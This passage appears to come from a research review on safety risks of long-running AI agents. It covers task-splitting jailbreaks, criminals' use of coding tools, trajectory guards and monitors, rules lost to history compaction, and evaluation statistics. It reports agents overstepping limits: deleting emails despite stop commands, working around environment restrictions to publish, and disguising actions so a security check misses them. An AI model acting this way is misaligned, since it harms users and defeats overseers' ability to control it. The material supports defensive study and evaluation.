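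Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection with a single planted message. Task injection, the longer attack, raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o. It made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash (41.0% to 43.1%) and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted both attacks completely. The single message was a blunt instruction to put the malicious task first, whereas the longer attack disguised the task and adapted to the agent, so the higher success rates can't be attributed to length alone.

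In AgentHazard, a judge assessed the same runs after each step. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in IFlow, the judge rated 23.5% of runs harmful after the first step and 67.6% after the third. A test that stopped after one step would have missed most of these failures. But a harmful job in three parts is usually incomplete after the first, so the rise doesn't show that the agent became less careful. The rate fell to 64.2% for complete runs. Harm can't disappear from the record of a run, so the judge must have been inconsistent in at least a few cases.

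A better test would keep the goal and its pieces the same and vary only the amount of harmless work between the pieces. Hadeliya and colleagues ran a similar test using padding, but their tasks stated the harm openly. Refusals rose in one model and fell in another.

### What criminals do

The best field evidence comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 4, 2026 report by Cisco's threat research group, Talos. Talos studied logs of what criminals had typed into AI coding tools. The criminals had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some had split risky work between sessions and files so that no single request revealed the work's purpose.

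Mascellino (2026) put task splitting in the headline of *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, but it was only one of several methods criminals used. One of the most common was claiming to own the systems involved, which models often accepted without proof. Cisco Talos gives no success rates for any method, and its sample consists of people careless enough to leak their logs. The evidence therefore shows that criminals split tasks, but not how often they do so or how much it helps them.

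One case shows why a late refusal may not be enough. A user who claimed to be testing the defences of a home network got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly once the conversation revealed that the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

In another case, a model first described a mass-mailing project as close to phishing, then dropped that assessment after the user claimed that the recipients were former customers. It also made up an explanation for evidence that contradicted the claim. This resembles a self-jailbreak, although the user supplied the first excuse.

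### Judging where a run is heading

If no single action reveals the harm, a guard has to consider the run so far and what is likely to happen next. Two systems from 2026 do this before each action. But they sometimes stop harmless work, because a run that will end in harm can look much like a harmless one.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network that condenses the run so far into a fixed-size list of numbers, updated at each step. The network uses this summary and the proposed action to predict the next state and produce two scores. One estimates whether the action is harmful now, and the other estimates whether the run is building up to harm. In training, the target for the second score was 1 for the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 for earlier steps.

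The guard blocks an action if the first score is too high. It pauses the run if a combination of the first score and recent values of the second is too high. To set each threshold, the researchers recorded the highest score in each of n safe runs and sorted these from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the kth value, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

or n if that is smaller. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, this is the 95th value. The target applies to whole runs, so it takes into account that each run contains many checks. But it holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A much longer run has more chances to exceed it.

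The table shows the results on four test sets. A false alarm means that the guard interrupted a safe run at least once.

| Test set | Harmful runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

SafetyDrift is the only test set that focuses on risk that builds up gradually, and DreamGuard was trained on other runs from the same set. DreamGuard stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of SafetyDrift's harmful runs. Llama Guard 4 caught 40.7% of the harmful runs and raised false alarms on 77.8% of the safe ones. But the sample was probably small. Every tested guard's catch rate and false-alarm rate on SafetyDrift is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that DreamGuard raised one false alarm in 27 safe runs. That result would be compatible with a true false-alarm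 rate of up to about 19%.

Even a moderate false-alarm rate is a problem if harmful runs are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and the guard performs as it did on ASSE-Security. In 100,000 runs, it would catch about 77 of the 100 harmful ones and interrupt about 9,800 safe ones, or roughly 127 false alarms for every harmful run it caught.

Lin, Yu and colleagues also ran the guard alongside a GPT-5.1 agent as it worked on 100 cases. With the guard, the agent handled 72.9% of unsafe cases safely, up from 18.8%, while its success on harmless cases fell only from 94.2% to 90.4%. Each run had at most six steps.

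Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a larger guard, Vanguard, to write a few sentences forecasting what the agent will probably do next. Vanguard then reads the run so far and this forecast, and labels the run "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". Only the "unsafe" label stops the agent. Training rewarded forecasts for matching what happened and for leading to the correct label.

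With a Qwen3-32B agent, Vanguard reduced the attack success rate on AgentLAB from 28.8% to 8.8% and the failure rate on LPS-Bench from 84.2% to 7.5%. The forecasts seem to help, since without them the average attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3% and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

The AgentLAB attacks were probably weaker in Xiong and colleagues' tests than in the original study. Xiong and colleagues used equal numbers of tool-chaining and memory-poisoning cases, and the attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time without a guard. In the original study, these two attacks succeeded against a Qwen-3 model 72% of the time on average. The large improvement on LPS-Bench may also not carry over fully to other tasks, because the guard's training data covered the same four kinds of planning mistake that LPS-Bench tests.

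*JANUS* doesn't report a false-alarm rate. The closest figure comes from AgentDojo, where the agent completed 68.0% of 97 harmless tasks both with and without the guard. This suggests the guard rarely stopped work that would have succeeded, but it could have stopped runs that would have failed anyway. The results on AgentLAB and LPS-Bench don't include a similar check, which matters because a guard that stopped every run would also reduce attack success to zero.

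It is also unclear whether either guard would work on runs that last for hours. Vanguard's training examples included at most 6,000 characters (roughly 1,000 words) of the run so far. When it was given only the first quarter of each run, the failure rate on LPS-Bench rose from 7.5% to 49.8%. DreamGuard's summary stays the same size however long the run lasts, which keeps each check to about 25 milliseconds. But the summary may lose details from hours earlier, such as which folder contains the phone numbers.

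Both guards also judge each run separately, so neither would notice if a criminal split a task across sessions. Detecting this would require something like the search through past requests that *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* proposes.

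## Can a long-running agent cause harm when nobody is attacking it?

Yes, an agent can break its user's rules while doing a task the user wanted done, even when nobody is trying to trick it. During a long run, the agent may stop following a rule it was given hours earlier. It also has more chances to exceed its permissions if it keeps trying after every setback.

### A rule that is still in the history

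Shen and colleagues, who proved the proposition about hazards at safety-critical opportunities, also tested how often agents overlook an earlier rule. Their benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 tasks involving email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. In one task, the user asks the agent to back up a file of experimental data before deleting it. The conversation then turns to harmless topics, such as the literature of Kyoto. Later, the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file.

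Each task comes in four versions, which makes 412 in total. The history before the final request is either short or long (about 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation). The final request either repeats the rule about the backup or leaves it in the history. A program checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it made the backup before trying to delete the file.

GHOST is short for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns". The researchers call a failure a GHOST only if, in two matched runs with the long history, the agent completes the task safely when the final request repeats the rule and unsafely when it doesn't. With five repetitions of each task, every model had 515 matched pairs. The first three columns of figures show how often the agent completed the task unsafely.

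| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated | GHOST rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% (6.4–17.1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% (4.9–13.0) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% (4.5–14.0) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% (3.3–11.4) |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% (5.6–13.0) |
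| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% (21.6–34.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% (4.3–13.4) |

GPT-5.5 rarely failed when the history was short or the request repeated the rule. It failed about twelve times as often when it had to recall the rule from a long history. The wording of the final request can't explain the difference, because the short version used the same wording.

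The GHOST rate makes Llama-3.1-8B look better than it is. A pair counts toward the rate only if the agent completes the task safely with the reminder, and Llama did so 13.0% of the time. In about two thirds of those cases, it completed the task unsafely without the reminder, compared with 13% of such cases for GPT-5.5.

The rule was in the model's input throughout, and 6,000 tokens is very little for a current model. Shen and colleagues point out that the comparison alone doesn't show that forgetting caused the failures. A model could also have detected the rule but treated it as no longer applicable. The test also provides little evidence about how the failure rate changes over hundreds of thousands of tokens of real work.

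### Storing the rules outside the conversation

Shen and colleagues' remedy, STAR-Guard, keeps the user's rules in a separate library. A language model reads each user message as it arrives and looks for rules that should last. For each one, it records what the rule covers, which action triggers it and what it requires. When the user later starts or resumes a task, the system finds the rules that apply and adds them to the request.

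An ordinary program then checks every tool call before it runs. If the agent tries to delete the file without a backup, the program makes the backup itself, confirms that it worked, and then allows the deletion. If the user has prohibited an action outright, the program blocks it.

With STAR-Guard, Qwen3.5-4B's rate of unsafe completions fell from 31.1% to 1.9%, and GPT-5.5 had none. Zero failures on 103 tasks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

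Shen and colleagues warn that intervening this firmly reduces task completion somewhat, but their results show little sign of this. Safe completions rose for every model, for example from 76.3% to 94.0% for GPT-5.5. Total completions, safe and unsafe, fell slightly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 89.3% to 88.7%, and substantially only for Llama, from 28.5% to 17.9%.

The program's checks probably leave few tasks unfinished because the program can repair an unsafe action instead of just blocking it. When Qwen3.5-4B had the checks but no reminders, its unsafe completions fell by 29 points and its safe completions rose by 30. But every rule in SCARBench requires some step before a sensitive action, which suits this kind of repair. If the user says never to delete a file, the program can't repair a deletion, so such rules could leave more tasks unfinished. Every task also contains a rule that still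 applies, so the results don't show how often STAR-Guard would enforce a rule the user no longer wants.

Simpler measures did much less for Qwen3.5-4B. A general reminder to follow earlier requirements reduced unsafe completions only from 31.1% to 28.0%. Replacing the history with a summary raised them to 35.3%.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an agent started deleting the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had told the agent, which ran on OpenClaw (the framework that also appeared in AgentHazard), to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until told to. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the conversation. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on, and Yue ran to the computer to stop it by hand. Windows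 Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed compaction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which, in Yue's words, "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) repeats this explanation but attributes it to Yue.

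The loss of the original instruction may not fully explain what happened. According to Windows Central, Yue had previously deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed some. The loss also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new instructions. Perhaps the software didn't pass Yue's messages to the model while it was busy, in which case better safety training would not have helped. The agent later wrote that it had violated the original instruction, but this is weak evidence about what was in its input during the deletions, because its input by then included Yue's complaints.

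Experiments show that compaction can cause this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled a test on Yue's case. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens, the system compacted the history, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

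The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", so they probably came from only about 20 different summaries, which makes these percentages imprecise.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gives more direct evidence of cause. Seven models had to follow rules such as not emailing anyone outside the company. They never broke a rule while it was in full view, but they did so in 30% of runs after compaction. Chen then edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen put the rule back.

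The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. The rate was between 7% and 13% for all three agents tested when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and between 33% and 93% when DeepSeek or Claude models wrote them. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use because Chen deliberately kept the summaries short.

Compaction increased violations much less for rules that safety training also teaches. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies but by only 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction doesn't change a model's training, but a company's email policy may exist only in the text that compaction replaces.

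Compaction is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the deletions in Yue's inbox. Neither Willison nor Windows Central reproduces the summary, which would show whether the instruction had disappeared.

Instructions about what to leave alone seem especially likely to be lost when an agent's history is summarized. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions with real users. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements for features, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent that forgets a feature can often recover it from the files it has been working on, but an instruction not to touch the payment code usually isn't in any file.

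The losses also add up, because each summary builds on the one before. In one test, agents were told to rebuild a program from scratch and given three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on their tasks with frequent compaction as with little, so a developer who looked only at task scores would not notice the missing rules.

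### An agent that doesn't give up

An agent that keeps trying to get past a restriction can cause harm even if it forgets nothing. Each attempt raises the overall chance that one will succeed, as with repeated jailbreak attempts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how this happened inside the company. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. When it hit a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

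In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement and was told to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions ask participants to submit results as a pull request, a public proposal to change the code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its environment's restrictions should have prevented this, but after about an hour it found a way around them.

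OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The consequences were mild because the content was harmless, but closing the request would have been just as ineffective if it had contained confidential data.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing so the check would miss it. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that this was the purpose.

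OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained the model to remember them. OpenAI says this training kept the model aligned for longer, but gives no figures. If so, some of what looked like excessive persistence was partly due to the model forgetting its instructions.

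OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive than if the monitor ended the run, but this approach relies on users to look carefully each time. The company also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

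OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process on the machine that the model had permission to shut down. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

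OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over the next several weeks. It doesn't say how many runs this covers, so we can't calculate a failure rate. The replays also used known kinds of failure, so they are weak evidence about new ones.

### How risk builds up in ordinary tasks

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, the source of the test set on which DreamGuard performed best, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to measure how risk grows from step to step. They ran a Claude Sonnet agent 357 times on 40 simulated tasks, such as writing to clients or fixing failing tests. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They then used fixed rules to assign one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent reached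 "violated" if it read sensitive data and then did something irreversible over the network.

They modelled the levels as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. If P is the table of these chances for a single step, the chance of going from level i to a violation within h steps is

(P^h)ᵢ,violated

Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step and a 46% chance within five steps. The results varied greatly by type of task.

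| Type of task | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% from any level |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Under 5% from any level |
| Debugging | 2 of 67 | Under 5% from any level |

The 100% figure is probably too high because the rules are mostly based on which tool the agent used, not on what it sent. An agent that read customer records, removed every name and emailed a harmless summary would still count as having leaked data.

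Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from their model, a chain with no state for finishing the task safely. A run in the chain can only stay where it is or move towards a violation. In reality, 86 of the 90 system administration runs ended without a violation.

Their monitor uses these probabilities to warn of violations. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. However, the monitor has access to the task type. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full data and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Most of the monitor's accuracy could therefore come from the task type alone. The study is better evidence that risk depends on whether a task combines sensitive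 data with a way to send it out.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated scenarios of up to four turns. An AI judge rated 47.1% of runs unsafe on average. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. The tasks were not purely ordinary, because another model played a user who pressed the agent to hurry or skip checks. Real users also do this, but rarely as consistently.

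It can also be unclear whether the agent did anything wrong. In one scenario, the user asks for a list of old files that might be worth deleting, then tells the agent to remove the largest batch without confirming each item. The judge rated the deletion unsafe because the user had not approved the exact files, though some users would consider their instruction a clear order. Pairs of people reviewed 160 runs and agreed in only 80% of them on whether the agent had behaved safely.

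To measure the effect of length, Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios with a four-turn limit and with a ten-turn limit. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% with the shorter limit to 49.4% with the longer one. More than half of the increase came from the long-horizon instability category, where the share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. In a category about agents drifting from their original objective, the share stayed at 62.9%.

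This increase is much smaller than it would be if runs that hadn't yet failed had the same chance of failing on every turn. At that constant rate, if 43.3% of runs failed within four turns, about 76% would fail within ten. Some runs ended before the limit, which explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that the agents vulnerable to this kind of pressure mostly failed early.

### Forgetting, misreading permission or knowingly crossing a limit

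An agent that breaks a rule may have forgotten it, may have thought it had permission, or may have known it was crossing a limit. The remedy depends on the cause. A library of rules helps an agent that forgets, but not one that knows the rule and works around it.

Anthropic draws a related distinction between overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. In one of its examples, an agent exceeded its permission after being asked to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program's code. But an agent can knowingly cross a limit without having its own goal, as OpenAI's model did when it evaded the security check to solve the problem it had been given.

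The best test for forgetting is to put the rule back and run the agent again from the same point. Chen did this with GLM-5.1, and the violations disappeared. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. Forgetting can't explain those 13, because the agent had just read the instruction. In at least one session, the summary had also turned the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. The agent could then have taken "continue" as permission to delete.

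Timing can also rule out forgetting as the cause of cheating. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their input. The cheating may have contributed to the loss of the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in the summary.

Agents seem to misread their permissions often in short runs. Jia and colleagues analysed 170 unsafe runs and most often blamed poor reasoning about what the agent had authority to do (48 runs), followed by giving in to pressure (40). In 93 of the 170, the agent first behaved unsafely within two turns, before it had much time to forget anything.

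The strongest evidence that an agent knew about a limit is that it says so while getting around it, as OpenAI's model did with the security check. An agent's failure to mention the limit proves little, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its behaviour. This makes the public pull request harder to classify. The model had conflicting instructions and may have chosen the wrong ones by mistake. Working around the restrictions for an hour looks more deliberate, but the model could have treated them as a technical fault, and OpenAI doesn't report the model's reasoning in that case. Rerunning the task after telling the model that the restriction is intentional would help settle the question. If the model then stopped, it had probably misunderstood the restriction before. If it still looked for a way around, forgetting or misunderstanding the restriction would not be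 a plausible explanation.

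## What should a long-horizon safety test measure and report?

The same runs can look safe or dangerous depending on what the tester counts as a failure. The tester also has to decide how to treat runs that end early and how far beyond the tested length the results apply.

### Scoring the same runs in different ways

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks of up to four steps each, and a judge labels every step. In these invented results, run E ends after two steps because the agent refuses to continue. The last column shows the worst harm in each run, rated from 0 to 10.

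| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Task finished | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Yes | 0 |
| B | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Yes | 1 |
| C | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Yes | 10 |
| D | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Yes | 3 |
| E | Safe | Safe | – | – | No | 0 |

A test that stopped after the first step would report no failures. Judging only the last step of each run gives a failure rate of 40%, and counting every run with a failure at any step gives 60%. Two runs continued after an unsafe step and one of them became safe again, so the recovery rate is 50%. Only run A finished its task without an unsafe step, so the safe completion rate is 20%. The worst harm in each run averages 2.8, and most of that comes from run C.

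The right measure depends on the kind of harm. If an agent can send emails or delete files, a failure at any step matters, because later good behaviour doesn't undo it. If the agent is drafting a document that nobody reads until the end, it may be enough to check the last step. The time to the first failure helps a company decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised. Safe completion matters in nearly every case, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

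The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. Jamil and Schmitt ranked eight models by how often the first reply was unsafe, and again by how often a safe first reply was followed later by an unsafe one. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order between the two rankings. Their judge also had a middle label for replies that revealed relevant medical information but gave no advice the user could act on. Of the 224 conversations that started safely and had their first unsafe reply at the third turn, 93 had a middle-label reply at the second, a warning sign that a judge with only two labels would miss.

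*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found only two that weighted failures by severity. The others could count an unnecessary notification the same as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

### Survival curves

Many runs end before anything goes wrong, so their time to first failure is unknown. Statisticians call such runs censored, as they do patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends. Leaving censored runs out would make failures look too common, and assuming they would have stayed safe forever would make failures look too rare.

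The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each step t, let nₜ be the number of runs still under observation that have been safe so far, and let dₜ be the number that fail for the first time at that step. The estimated hazard is dₜ/nₜ, and the estimated share of runs that are still safe after step t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

In the invented example, two of five runs fail at step 2, so S(2) is 60%. The value at step 4 depends on why run E ended. If E had run out of time, only A and C would be under observation at step 4, and one of them fails, so S(4) would be 60% × 1/2 = 30%. But E ended with a refusal and can't fail later, so it still counts as a safe run at step 4. One of three runs then fails, and S(4) is 60% × 2/3 = 40%. The estimator relies on the assumption that censored runs would have faced the same hazard as the runs that continued, so a tester has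 to record why each run ended.

Some researchers already apply this method to conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, rates each reply from −3 to 3 and counts the first score below 2 as a failure. It treats conversations that are still safe after ten turns as censored. The trained models stayed safe for longer than the originals, even when the researchers moved the threshold.

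A regression can then estimate how the hazard depends on the model or the test conditions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses

log[hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))] = αₜ + Xᵢβ

where hᵢ(t) is the hazard for agent i at step t, and Xᵢ describes the conditions it faced. The separate αₜ for each step lets the hazard rise or fall over time. The study followed agents for up to 20 steps, until they made a claim that ended the episode. It also reports the area under the survival curve, which is the average number of steps before the event, up to the limit of the test. For the five invented runs, this average is 3.2 out of a possible 4.

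A survival curve can't show what happens after the longest run. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measured when models became inconsistent under pressure. The riskiest quarter of conversations had a median survival of 4.1 to 4.6 rounds, depending on the statistical model. The low-risk group's median was about 8, but the test ended there, so the true median could be much higher.

### What 300 safe runs can show

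Suppose a tester completes 300 runs of 20 steps and sees no failures. If every step has the same hazard h, the chance of 6,000 safe steps in a row is (1 − h)^6,000. The 95% upper limit is the hazard at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − h)^6,000 = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 0.05%

At that hazard, a run of 1,000 steps would fail with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000, or about 39%. The agent could be far safer, but the test can't rule out a risk that high. To get the upper limit for a 1,000-step run below 1%, the tester would need about 300,000 safe steps, from either 15,000 runs of 20 steps or 300 runs of 1,000. The longer runs are better evidence because they include the later steps.

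If we don't assume a constant hazard, the 300 runs show only that the risk over 20 steps is at most about 1%. The risk over longer runs depends on how the hazard changes as a run continues. The table uses the Weibull distribution that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, with three values of the shape parameter κ.

| Hazard over time | Highest risk over 1,000 steps that fits 300 safe runs of 20 steps |
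|---|---|
| Falling (κ = 0.6) | 10% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 39% |
| Rising (κ = 1.5) | 97% |

Even the last row could be too optimistic. If the system compacts the history at step 200 and the summary leaves out a safety rule, the hazard could jump from nearly zero to several percent, and 20-step runs would miss the jump no matter how many were done.

Runs may also depend on each other. Suppose the 300 runs are ten repeats of 30 tasks, and each task either always leads to a failure or never does. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the 20-step risk rises from 1% to 9.5%. Counting all 6,000 steps as independent observations would greatly overstate what the test shows.

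Results on ordinary tasks give some idea of how unreliable short tests can be. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 trajectories from nine models and found that success fell with length on every task that wasn't trivial for the model. How fast it fell depended almost as much on the task's structure as on the model. It concluded that passing a test of typical length is almost no guide to performance twenty steps later.

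### Does the hazard really fall during a run?

The evidence for a falling hazard is weaker than it first appeared. Hamilton and Ord inferred a falling hazard from curves that compare success on short and long tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't show how the hazard changes within a task. A mix of easier and harder tasks could produce the same curve even if the hazard were constant or rising within every task.

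Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these possibilities. As Ord explained in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success if the hazard is constant. Completing a 20-minute task once should then be as likely as completing an equally difficult 10-minute task twice. Two 10-minute successes are more likely than one 20-minute success if the hazard rises during a run, and less likely if it falls.

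Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, all five leading models showed signs of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, three of the five leading models for which this comparison was possible showed such signs. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed signs of a rising hazard.

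These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as longer tasks having the same mix of difficulty as shorter ones. An apparent rise in the hazard could mean that errors build up during a run, or that tasks which take people longer are especially hard for AI. The data also cover task failures, not safety failures. To measure how the hazard changes, a tester would have to run the same task at several lengths, many times each.

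### Controls for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The result wouldn't show that the new drug is better, and comparisons of attack success rates often have the same flaw. For instance, one study may sample a single reply per request while another samples many and scores only the worst.

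A tester needs the same goal in a short and a long form to isolate the effect of length. For example, a user could tell an agent never to email customer data outside the company, and later ask it to send a report that contains such data. The tester could place 10, 100 or 1,000 steps of harmless work between the rule and the request, and keep everything else the same. SCARBench also uses matched versions with short and long histories. The harmless work should be of the same kind at every length, because different kinds can affect a model differently.

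The test also has to keep the number of opportunities for harm fixed across lengths. Otherwise, the agent could fail more often in the longer version even if it is equally careful at each opportunity. A separate test can let the opportunities grow with length to estimate the total risk of a realistic long run.

Each run needs a harmless counterpart to detect over-refusal. In this example, the agent could be allowed to send the same report to a colleague inside the company. If it refuses both requests after 1,000 steps, it may have become confused or overcautious. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed measured only safety, so those benchmarks can't distinguish a careful agent from one that does nothing.

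The number of tries matters as much as the length of a run. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can change the ranking of attacks on the open model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which hides the request in a science-fiction story. When each attack was limited to five replies per goal, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. In that comparison, the rewriting attack also had only one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal.

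A fair baseline is to send the original request, unchanged, with as many tries as the attack gets. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama 2, an AI judge found no harmful answers to 50 requests on the first try, but found at least one for half of the requests within 100 tries. An attack that also succeeds on half of the requests within 100 tries may therefore work no better than repeating the request.

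Equal numbers of tries don't guarantee equal effort, because one try may use 500 tokens and another 50,000. Fixing the total number of tokens instead gives short runs more tries. A budget of one million tokens allows 1,000 runs of 1,000 tokens but only ten runs of 100,000. A test should therefore report one comparison with equal tries and another with equal total tokens, and show how success changes as the budget grows.

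The judge also has to stay the same, as the reshuffled attack rankings in *MT-JailBench* showed. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks written in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When an AI judge scored how specific and convincing the replies were, the rate was 2.7%. Of 50 replies the researchers reviewed by hand, 31 only translated the request back into English.

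Even a fixed judge can make an agent look more dangerous on longer runs than it is. If a judge wrongly flags one safe step in 1,000, it will flag about 2% of safe 20-step runs but 63% of safe 1,000-step runs, assuming its mistakes are independent. Testers should therefore check the judge on both short and long runs that people have confirmed to be safe.

### Measuring rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when they gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next token, and each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the models instead gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, at least one reply was harmful for 74.0% of the requests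 to Llama and 63.9% of those to Qwen.

To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then correct for the steering. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the original model and 1 in 10 from the steered copy. Each time it appears, it counts as only 1/1,000 of a harmful reply. If p is the original model's probability for reply x, q is the steered copy's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

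(1/k) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

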